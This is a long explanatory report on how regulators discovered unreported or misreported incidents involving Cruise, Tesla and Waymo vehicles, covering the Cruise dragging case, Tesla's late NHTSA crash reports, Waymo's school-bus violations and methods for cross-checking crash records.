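The connection worked at the last briefing of the day, which was with the city's transport, police and fire officials. The officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the full video. One described noticing the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

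Insurance Journal reported that two people familiar with the video had told Bloomberg the dragging was easy to miss. Their account is believable, because the video showed nine camera views at once and the dragging was visible in one of them. A viewer with a bad connection could have overlooked it.

### How the DMV found out

The dragging became public on October 6, when *Forbes* published an account from Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Peskin had told a *Forbes* reporter on October 4 that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet or more. Quinn Emanuel doesn't identify his source, but city officials had watched the full video on October 3. The reporter asked Cruise about his claim, and Cruise chose not to respond.

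The DMV, by contrast, wrote in its suspension order that it learned of the second movement only through a discussion with another government agency (California DMV, 2023), which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. The order doesn't date the conversation, but on October 10 the DMV wrote to Cruise asking for footage from nine cameras, running well past the collision. If the conversation prompted that letter, the DMV found out within a week after its briefing.

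Cruise didn't send the footage straight away. On October 13, it showed the DMV about nine minutes of video from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and dragging most clearly. Officials asked for the nine-camera version, and Cruise uploaded it the same day.

NHTSA staff spoke to Cruise the same day and, according to Cruise employees at the meeting, said they had learned about the dragging only by watching the video file. On October 16 NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It covered four incidents, including two that had appeared only on social media.

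Also on October 16, DMV and highway patrol officials told Cruise that it had misled them. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver and its permit to test driverless cars (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

The utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, was making its own inquiries. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023) is a sworn account of them by the commission's lead analyst for driverless cars. The commission asked Cruise for video on October 5. On October 11, Kong met DMV staff and heard that they were trying to get a longer video from Cruise. Cruise took the full 14 days it had to answer the commission. It wrote that the car had pulled over but did not mention that a woman was underneath, although the video it sent showed her.

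The DMV and the commission have overlapping authority over driverless cars, as the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out. In this case, the overlap gave each agency's staff a reason to ask what the other had received, though companies may complain about answering to both.

### The dispute over the DMV's video

The DMV says that the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. Almost all the Cruise employees who attended say Wood played the full version, though one agrees with the DMV.

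Each side has some evidence. The meeting's agenda supports the DMV, because it linked to a 12-second clip. Staff had requested that clip overnight, before they knew about the dragging, with instructions to cut it after the woman landed in front of the car. Kong's testimony that the DMV wanted a "longer" video may add little, because the DMV's October 10 letter had asked for footage starting a minute before the collision, which would have been longer than even Cruise's full video. In Cruise's favor, Wood said the history on his media player listed only the full video. When Cruise showed the six-camera version on October 13, a DMV official also reportedly objected that this wasn't the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view.

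A forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Wood had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that a bad connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end. That would explain most of the evidence, but Cruise would still be responsible for the omission, because its staff knew the connection was bad and didn't describe the dragging aloud.

### Cruise's explanation and the regulators' answer

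On the day of the suspension, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies, "including the full video". This was true of NHTSA. Kong swore that it was untrue of the commission. She said a Cruise employee had told her by phone that the car stopped immediately, and that he hadn't offered any footage. The employee says he did offer it, and internal messages from October support him. But the talking points he was using left out the dragging, so an official who declined the video would not have known that the video showed it.

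Cruise also explained that the car had moved because California requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, and pulling over is one way to do that. The requirement does not explain why Cruise failed to disclose what happened when the car moved. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, came closer to explaining this when he told the DMV's director that Cruise had concentrated on showing that a human driver caused the crash. Another executive argued that NHTSA could have asked questions at the meeting or after it received the video.

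The regulators held that Cruise had to tell them about the dragging without being asked. A highway patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to do so. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by omitting essential facts, even without intending to mislead. The California DMV cited the omission when it suspended both permits, and in its order on the passenger permit it classed the omission as misrepresenting safety information. The regulators have the better argument, since Cruise's plan worked only if officials spotted the dragging themselves.

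It is harder to tell whether anyone meant to deceive the regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and found that the evidence didn't establish intent. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA on the same day. That is a good argument against a coordinated plan, but it applies less to individual employees who kept quiet when the picture froze. Some staff later recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed, and one remembered words to the effect of "we dodged a bullet".

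The law firm worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) told the commission that the report was inaccurate and incomplete, and objected to its use of the city briefing as evidence of good faith.

In November 2024, ten months after the law firm's report, Cruise resolved a criminal charge by admitting that it gave NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The false record was presumably a written report, since the video was complete. A company may have several reasons to accept such an agreement, but the admission is still stronger evidence than the law firm's finding, at least about what Cruise filed with NHTSA.

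Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement, a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA, and $112,500 to the commission, which was the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information. These payments total about $2.1 million, and losing its permits cost Cruise far more.

### What the discovery depended on

Agencies that compare notes can discover that a company gave them different accounts, but not something that every account leaves out. If Cruise had shown everyone the same short clip, the DMV and NHTSA would have found no discrepancy. Cruise's accounts differed mainly because nobody coordinated them. Different employees went to different briefings, some without knowing about the dragging, and only Wood attended all four video briefings that day. A more disciplined company could have kept its accounts consistent, although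 it would also have had to refuse a direct request for the full video or falsify the footage.

Whether a single regulator would have discovered the dragging depends on which one it was. NHTSA would have discovered it without help, because it had asked for the video before its briefing. The commission would have seen it by October 19, because it had requested footage before it spoke to the DMV. The DMV was in the weakest position, because it had watched a presentation but had no copy of the video, and Cruise had decided that its passenger permit didn't require the DMV's written collision report. If the DMV had been the only regulator, its only lead might have been a politician's claim in *Forbes*.

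Even without the full video, investigators could have worked out that the car had moved. There was a trail of blood, and a Cruise engineer noted that outsiders could compare footage from before the impact with bystanders' footage of where the car ended up. But Cruise might still have been able to argue that the car had simply needed 20 feet to stop. The video ruled that out by showing the car stop and then start again. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency argued that complete video and audio may be the best evidence for checking what a company tells officials, and wanted any settlement to set standards for providing those recordings.

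The injured woman's testimony doesn't appear in the regulators' accounts of how they found out. She later received $8 million from Cruise, SFist (2024) reported. If the agencies had missed the dragging, a lawsuit might have exposed it, but probably much later. Her injuries helped expose it sooner because they brought firefighters, police and reporters to the crash and gave Cruise a reason to brief so many officials within a day. If the car had dragged an empty stroller, the software would have had the same fault, but far fewer people would have looked into it.

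As part of its September 2024 settlement with NHTSA, Cruise disclosed that it had reviewed its past crash reports and added missing details to four of them. All four crashes happened at low speed, and nobody died or was severely injured.

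## Tesla: crashes that the maker's data missed or that were reported late

Tesla sells its cars to the public, and when one crashes, the company may learn of it from the car's data, from a person or not at all. Cruise, by contrast, ran its own robotaxis and had a video clip of the October crash within minutes. About 3.2 million Teslas in the United States have "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. NHTSA concluded in April 2024 that Tesla was unaware of some crashes involving Autopilot, its simpler driver assistance system, including severe ones. In August 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted months after the crashes.

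### How a crash reaches the maker

Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile phone network. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), published as the agency closed its Autopilot investigation, says that Tesla mostly receives this data when a crash sets off a small explosive charge. These charges inflate the air bags, tighten the seat belts and raise the hood to soften the blow to a pedestrian.

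Investigators reconstruct a crash from camera video, the car's data logs and the event data recorder, which stores readings such as speed and braking from the last seconds before an impact. Tesla's crash reports list which of these the company has, and sometimes it has only part of the video or none. NHTSA closely studied 143 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in front of it. In 34 of them, the agency had too little data to work out how long the driver could have seen the hazard before the crash.

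A Tesla may fail to upload its crash data if it has no signal or if the crash breaks its antenna. Broken equipment is a particular problem because it is most likely in the worst crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman points to fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because of the damage. After a crash in Handan, China, Tesla said it had "no way of knowing whether or not Autopilot was engaged", according to testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature. The damage had kept Tesla from retrieving the data remotely, although the car had also stored data on board.

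A far more common reason Tesla receives no data about a crash is that no explosive charge fires, such as the kind that inflates an air bag. In NHTSA's national crash data for 2021, air bags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that police recorded. Some of the other 82% are serious. Tesla notes that the federal database of fatal crashes includes some with no deployment and some "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". Those object types presumably include pedestrians and cyclists, since a person's body may not slow a car enough to fire its air bags. Yet NHTSA's order makes a crash reportable whenever the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist with the system engaged.

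NHTSA's investigators found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telematics. In 2022, before that finding, Ross Gerber, an investor who had boasted that FSD had never caused a crash, told a reporter that "Tesla's aware of each incident" because it "records everything that happens", according to The Columbian.

### Notice from people

Most of the other makers NHTSA questioned about similar systems learned of crashes mainly from their customers. A driver files a claim, and the company then asks for information or inspects the car. Police can also report a crash, but the officer usually has only the driver's word on whether the software was on. A California Highway Patrol spokesperson told the same reporter, "We're not experts on how to pull that kind of data."

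Each report under the Standing General Order has a field for how the company learned of the crash. In Tesla's late reports, the entries included an employee's verbal notification, an emailed request for data, a data privacy request and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents. The reporting staff seem to have learned of some crashes by chance, when a driver asked for data or a colleague mentioned the crash.

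NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the opening notice for a later investigation, gives the sources for nine crashes in which glare, dust or something similar had impaired the cameras. NHTSA learned of seven from reports under the order or from the press, and of two from the manufacturer. None came from consumer complaints or early warning reports. Nine crashes are too few to generalize from, but without the order NHTSA might have had very little to investigate.

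### What the gap does to a crash count

Suppose police record 1,000 crashes in which a driver assistance system was on. If these crashes resemble others, air bags deploy in 180 of them. If one in ten of those 180 cars has a broken antenna or no signal, the maker gets automatic notice of 162 crashes but not of the other 838.

The share of crashes Tesla learns about may well be higher, because seat belt tighteners can fire when air bags don't and many Autopilot crashes happen at highway speed. Tesla's published statistics now also have a category for minor collisions. SamJoe, a member of a Cybertruck owners' forum, quoted a Tesla FAQ from about the same time, in which the company said telemetry notifies it of "major or minor collisions". If that is accurate, the gap has probably narrowed since NHTSA described it.

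The share is smaller if crashes not reported to police are included. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimates that 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Tesla also says that about 72% of the crashes police recorded in 2023 involved only property damage. On those figures, the 1,000 recorded crashes would correspond to about 2,200 crashes in total, and Tesla's 162 would be roughly 7% of them.

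Most of the missing crashes are fender benders that the order doesn't cover, so a maker can miss hundreds of crashes without breaking the law. Leaving out these minor crashes mainly distorts comparisons. The legal problem is the smaller number of missing crashes that the order does cover, such as one that put someone in the hospital without setting off an air bag.

The table compares two makers whose systems are equally safe. Only the 18% figure it relies on comes from NHTSA. The lost uploads and the 50 crashes reported by customers are invented for the example.

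| | Maker with telematics | Maker without |
|---|---|---|
| Police-recorded crashes with the system on | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Learned from the car | 162 | 0 |
| Learned only from customers, lawsuits or news | 50 | 50 |
| Total the maker knows about | 212 | 50 |

The maker with telematics appears to have four times as many crashes, which makes the federal data hard to interpret. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all the driver assistance crashes reported, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla's drivers also use these systems more than other makers' customers do. When *The Washington Post* analyzed the data, Subaru came second with only 23 crashes, and the newspaper thought wider use probably explained much of the "enormous gulf", as Kelley Blue Book reported.

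NHTSA thought that telematics did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and other carmakers. It looked at what had happened in each crash rather than relying on report counts. Of 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, 59 involved a hazard that an attentive driver could have seen for at least five seconds. That finding doesn't depend on how many crashes Tesla missed, but it assumes that the crashes with data were reasonably typical of the rest.

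The same gap makes Tesla look safer in comparisons with human drivers. Its published safety figures count crashes in its own fleet that deployed an air bag or similar device, but its national average counts crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which is a broader group. Tesla argues that this is the federal data closest to its own measure. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected that the government also publishes figures for air bag crashes, which would have made a fairer comparison. The letter, which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, criticized Tesla for counting a crash as an FSD crash only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a collision, the crash is therefore in the federal data but not among Tesla's FSD crashes, so nobody can use one dataset to check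 the other directly.

### Audit query AQ25002

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened audit query AQ25002 to examine whether Tesla had followed the law on reporting crashes. The opening document, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), said NHTSA's defects office had noticed "numerous" Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of those crashes had to be reported within one or five days.

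The notice lists 123 reports. Tesla had filed many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. The report numbers are consistent with this, since the list includes every number from 9709 to 9715 and from 9829 to 9835. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault.

Whether the reports were legally late depends on the kind of fault. A signal from a car counts as notice under the order, so if crash data reached Tesla's computers but went unprocessed, the deadline was already running. If a defective part in the car never sent the data, Tesla may have had no notice until a person told it about the crash, and a report filed a year after the crash could still have been on time.

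NHTSA asked about both possibilities. Its first request for information went out on September 25, and a revised version, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), followed on October 10. Among other things, the agency wanted to know:

- when Tesla first had notice of each crash, and what explained the delay;
- which system outages since August 2021 might have affected its reporting;
- which parts in the cars had failed to communicate, leaving aside damage from the crash itself;
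- what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges a crash that its own data doesn't confirm;
- whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for reportable crashes.

Tesla listed the source of some late reports as "Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA asked what each employee had done to find those crashes and when the first employee had learned of them. The agency understood that Tesla had realized some data wasn't feeding into its reporting and had begun to work through the backlog.

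Tesla's search of its own records for more crashes is some evidence against deliberate concealment, since a company trying to hide crashes would be unlikely to look for more. Tesla's explanation resembles the one Honda gave for many of its missing injury claims, which its software had skipped. But it leaves open how long the fault lasted and why nobody noticed that reports had stopped arriving from part of the fleet. A company that usually files many reports a month could have set an alarm for an unexplained drop.

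Tesla sent an initial response on November 21. The same day, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity". It argued that its methods for identifying incidents were commercially valuable and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. So the public may never see the best available account of why the reports were late.

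More answers were due on January 16, 2026. That week, Tesla complained that answering three large NHTSA requests in short succession was "unduly burdensome", according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). For one of the other requests, about traffic violations, a keyword search had left 8,313 records for staff to read, at about 300 a day. The burden is real, though it also suggests that Tesla hadn't organized its records to make incidents easy to find.

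In October 2026, almost 14 months after the audit query opened, Electrek still described Tesla as under investigation over its crash reporting. Tesla could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, Claims Journal reported. If all 123 reports were violations in one series, the fine would reach the maximum after 41 days, so it would be no larger for reports six months late than for reports six weeks late.

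### Reports that never came

NHTSA could tell that the 123 reports were late because each one gives the date of the crash, which staff could compare with the date the report arrived. This check can't find crashes that Tesla never reported, because they have no entry.

NHTSA wrote in the September version of its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla and that Tesla might not have passed on. It told Tesla to list every such crash since August 2021, with the owner's name, the car's identification number and any lawsuit. In the October version, NHTSA dropped this demand and instead asked Tesla to describe how it handles complaints and lawsuits. NHTSA gave no reason in the new letter. The description may have been easier for Tesla to provide, but it wouldn't identify the missing crashes.

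In the October letter, NHTSA did ask why Tesla hadn't reported one specific crash under the order. *The Independent* had reported on the collision, which killed four people and which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. Tesla may have had data showing that no driver assistance was on, in which case the crash wasn't reportable. But under the order, an unconfirmed allegation that driver assistance was on can be enough to make a crash reportable.

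Tesla gave the clearest sign of missing reports during the investigation of FSD in poor visibility, when it said that limits in its data and crash labeling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA wrote in March 2026 that this "could have led to under-reporting" for parts of the period it was studying, but gave no estimate of the number of missing crashes. Tesla had said seven months earlier that it had fixed its data collection fault, but it isn't clear whether the labeling problem was part of that fault.

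One of the nine crashes in that investigation killed someone on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. It later judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The dates suggest but don't prove that the report and the update were connected. If they were, an earlier report might have led to an earlier update. NHTSA didn't state when Tesla first had notice of the crash, so it's unclear whether the report was late. Another crash in the investigation, report number 7181, is also on the list of 123.

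A filed report can still be missing details. Tesla first reported that a July 2025 crash, in which a car turning right hit an SUV at 2 miles per hour, caused only property damage. It later changed the entry to show that someone had gone to the hospital, according to Fortune (2026), citing Electrek. Injuries sometimes become apparent only afterward, and the order requires companies to update their reports, so the change alone doesn't show a violation. A journalist noticed it by comparing versions of the reports that NHTSA publishes.

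### The data in the Benavides case

A company may also have crash data and say it doesn't. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the data that the car had recorded around the moment of impact, but Tesla said it didn't have it. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs hired a self-described hacker, who found the data on a chip from the car. Tesla later acknowledged in court that a copy had been on its own servers all along, but denied hiding anything. One of its lawyers said that the company hadn't thought it had the data, and called its handling of the matter clumsy. A federal jury in Miami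 ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

The crash happened two years before the Standing General Order, so the order did not require Tesla to report it. But a regulator who reads "no data available" in a crash report has to work out, as the plaintiffs did, whether the data exists. Tesla's explanation may be true, but the company's search of its own servers missed a file that an outsider showed existed, and it took years and a lawsuit to establish this. Whenever a maker reports a failed upload in a fatal crash, a regulator could ask for a copy of the car's storage, provided someone has kept the car.

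### How journalists matched the crashes

*The Wall Street Journal* obtained similar data without a lawsuit. Its reporters bought computers from salvaged Teslas and had hackers extract the raw Autopilot data, according to Notebookcheck. They also collected crash reports from individual states and matched them to the entries Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

The *Journal* pieced together 222 of the more than 1,000 crashes Tesla had reported by then, according to a transcript of its video on VoiceTube. In 44 of them, a Tesla on Autopilot had veered suddenly, and in 31 it had failed to stop or yield for something in front of it. In Orlando, a Model 3 drove into the back of a police car that had stopped to help a disabled vehicle. Reporters could find matching records only for the 222 crashes, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

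They had to do this because Tesla redacts so much. Electrek found that the company blacks out the crash description and software version in 99.9% of its reports and claims both are confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. NHTSA receives Tesla's full text, but the redactions make it much harder for a victim's family or a local reporter to notice that an entry is wrong.

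Electrek matches crashes using the details Tesla leaves visible, which are the city, month, model, road type, speed and time. It converts the time to the local time zone, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that no other crash that month fits. By October 15, 2026, it had confirmed nine fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents.

In Moraine, Ohio, a car killed a motorcyclist, and every news outlet called it "a sedan". In its entry, Tesla identified the car as a Model X with driver assistance engaged. In Clute, Texas, a driver died after his car left the road, and police suggested a medical emergency. Tesla's entry lists a speed of 104 miles per hour, which didn't appear in any public account. None of this proves that the software caused these deaths. A driver who had lost consciousness might well have left the system on. Electrek also sometimes infers from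 the type of maneuver that a car was using FSD.

For eight of the nine crashes, Electrek's account covers what Tesla had told NHTSA but the public hadn't heard. The ninth is more relevant to missing reports. A Model Y crossed the median in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed a school board member in another car. Electrek saw the crash in the news, couldn't find it in the federal data, and flagged it as missing. It appeared in NHTSA's next release, so Tesla may have reported it on time but too late for the previous month's release.

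The public accounts of all nine crashes mentioned neither Autopilot nor FSD, and the evidence that a system was on came from Tesla's own filing. That limits this kind of checking, because if Tesla had filed nothing, a reporter could have collected every police report in the state and found nine fatal accidents with no apparent reason to ask NHTSA about them.

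## Waymo: checks against school-bus cameras, police records and insurance claims

A police report on a crashed Tesla may not show whether software was steering. Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, usually have nobody in the driver's seat, so video of one breaking a traffic law is evidence about its software. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, filmed Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses more than 20 times in the 2025–26 school year.

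### What the bus cameras recorded

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. When a camera on an Austin bus detects a possible violation, the footage goes to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard clips that don't seem to show an offense. The school district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the car's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo is the registered owner of its robotaxis, so it receives their citations.

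Austin's school district started looking for Waymo cars in its bus footage because of an incident in another state. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA saw a media report about it and opened an investigation on October 17. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists that one report and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. The district then reviewed its own video. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the assistant chief of the district's police said that none of its bus drivers had told the police about a Waymo car.

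By November 20 Austin ISD had found 19 cases since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past. The district described the cases in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). It demanded that the company keep its cars off the road during school pickup and drop-off hours, but Waymo refused.

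Waymo had also found the problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that its monitoring detected a car passing a bus on September 22, and that in October its engineers investigated a rise in such events. They traced the rise to an August software release, which could make a car waiting behind a school bus wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between November 5 and November 17.

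The district pointed out in its letter that five of the 19 cases came after November 5, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars didn't yet have it and all 19 cases had happened by November 14. The later cases are much stronger evidence. The district recorded another on December 1 and had counted 24 in total by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. One more followed on March 25.

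### What the federal investigators did

Education Week (2026) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one case. On January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

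A bus camera could film the car moving off, but Waymo's records were needed to show that a remote worker had given the car a wrong answer. This affects the remedy, because a software update that keeps cars stationary won't help much if a worker can tell them to go.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Education Week cites an estimate from state school transport directors that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. Waymo said its update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Testing that claim requires knowing how often Waymo's cars encounter a stopped school bus, but the district's cameras don't count the cars that stop. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in December 2025.

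On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations it counted happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the district's published count of 19 cases before the update ended and only five more by mid-January. NHTSA either left out many of the early Austin cases or knows of later ones that aren't public. Either is possible, because its filing lists only eight Austin citations and keeps confidential the number of incidents that came from Waymo, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

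### Whether Waymo had to report any of this

Waymo didn't have to report the individual school-bus cases under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, and Waymo's recall report says its cars didn't hit anyone or anything. If another driver had swerved to avoid a Waymo car and hit a lamppost, Waymo would have had to report it, because the order also covers crashes to which an automated vehicle allegedly contributed.

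On the day the NTSB opened its investigation, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day. It filed the required written report on January 28, within the five-day limit, according to NHTSA (2026).

The separate duty to tell NHTSA about safety defects did apply to the software fault, but the company decides when it has found a defect. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The head of NHTSA's defects office later cited the district's 19 cases in an email and asked whether Waymo planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, and the company filed its recall report on December 10. The email may have influenced the decision, though Waymo's chronology doesn't mention it.

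The school-bus cameras gave NHTSA evidence of a dangerous pattern that its reporting order doesn't cover, rather than exposing an unreported incident. They kept producing evidence after Waymo said it had fixed the fault.

California now has a rule that would cover some cases like these. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer there who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Because the DMV gets these notices from the company, it would have to compare them with police copies to find out if any were missing.

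Most driving errors happen where there is no camera and no police officer. A California Assembly document quotes an assessment of driverless cars that stopped unexpectedly on San Francisco's streets. According to the assessment, the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, because few people are out late at night to notice and many wouldn't think to call 911.

### Records that can confirm a crash report

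Crashes leave more records than illegal passings do, and an investigator can compare several of them.

| Record | What it includes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash reports | Crashes with the automated system on at any point from 30 seconds before impact | Minor damage when another vehicle hit the driverless car |
| California DMV collision reports | Crashes by cars in testing that caused damage, injury or death | Crashes outside California or outside testing |
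| Police records | Crashes that officers attended or someone reported to them | Minor crashes that nobody reported |
| Insurance claims | Crashes after which someone asked for payment | Crashes after which nobody claimed |

Waymo writes both the NHTSA and DMV reports. Comparing them can reveal a crash that it reported to only one agency, but not one that it reported to neither. Police records and insurance claims originate with other people, so they are more useful for finding crashes missing from both sets of reports. State Farm's claims files exposed Firestone's tire failures in the same way.

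A crash can be missing from one record because the company had no duty to report it there. Suppose a human driver backs into a stopped Waymo car in San Francisco and causes $600 of damage. If the Waymo car was testing, Waymo must report the crash to California, but since June 2025 it hasn't had to report such a crash to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the federal order now covers damage of $1,000 or less only if the driverless car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something itself. An investigator who ignored this change would wrongly accuse Waymo of hiding crashes.

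Other changes in 2025 made NHTSA's reports harder to check. Previously, a vehicle's manufacturer, its operator and the developer of its software might each have had to report the same crash. Now one report is usually enough. NHTSA said the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion, but they could also have revealed when one company failed to report a crash that its partner had reported. The agency also stopped requiring companies to confirm in writing each month that they had nothing new to report.

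Matching the records is slow. California's reports are PDF files whose layout has changed over the years, and *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) used ChatGPT to extract the details. NHTSA warns that its charts may count a crash twice when it can't tell that two reports describe the same one.

NHTSA can make a company do part of the work of matching claims to crash reports. During an earlier investigation of Waymo, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) required the company to list every related property damage claim and lawsuit, with the number of the crash report it had filed for each. If a claim has no report number, either the crash fell outside the reporting order or a report is missing. Waymo still compiles the list, but leaving out a claim would be risky because the claimant has a copy.

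### What matching studies have found

Researchers who match police records against hospital records and injury registries consistently find that police miss many injuries from ordinary road crashes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) summarizes several of these studies. In Queensland, Australia, about two-thirds of road injuries had no matching police record. A French study linked records for 59,714 casualties and found that police had recorded 37.7% of them, which implies that about 37,000 were missing. In New Zealand, police had records for fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants who went to hospital after a crash. The share recorded there varied with the victim's age, the severity of the injury and the length of the hospital stay.

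These figures come from before robotaxis were common, and police may well attend a larger share of crashes that involve a driverless car. But they show that police records are too incomplete to serve as a full list of crashes. A Waymo report with no matching police record is not unusual, and a crash missing from both could still have put someone in the hospital.

Researchers studying Waymo have mostly asked whether its cars crash less than human drivers do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), for example, compares NHTSA's reports of driverless crashes with the agency's national sample of police-reported crashes. Comparisons of crash rates rely on the company's list being complete. If a company left out a fifth of its crashes, its calculated crash rate would be a fifth lower than the true rate, and the calculation would not reveal the omission. The comparison is also biased against driverless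 cars, because the human figures leave out minor crashes that never reached the police, while a driverless car company has to report many of its own.

Waymo's researchers produced some of the best-known comparisons, including those covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles without a human driver. A 2024 paper by Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims instead of crash reports. Three of its six authors also appear on a Waymo safety paper cited in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which California's DMV sponsored. Waymo's involvement doesn't make its results wrong, and the company has mileage data that outsiders need. But a regulator looking for missing reports would want someone other than Waymo to compile the list of incidents it compares with Waymo's reports.

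Austin's school district had 19 violations on video by mid-November, while Waymo mentioned 12 citations in its recall report. The district counted every illegal passing since August 19, but Waymo included only citations that it linked to one software fault, and it says the faulty release didn't reach most of its cars until mid-September. This probably explains at least part of the difference, which isn't evidence that Waymo concealed anything.

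### Estimating what neither list contains

Matching two lists reveals the incidents that are on one and not the other. With one more step, it can also give an estimate of the incidents that are on neither:

Total incidents = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

Suppose a company has reported 80 crashes, police have recorded 50, and 40 are on both lists. The formula gives 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100 crashes.

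The company reported 40 of the 50 crashes that police recorded, or 80%. If those 50 are a fair sample of all the crashes, the company also reported about 80% of the total. It reported 80 crashes, so the total would be about 100. About 20 would then be missing from the company's list, including ten that police recorded and about ten that are on neither list.

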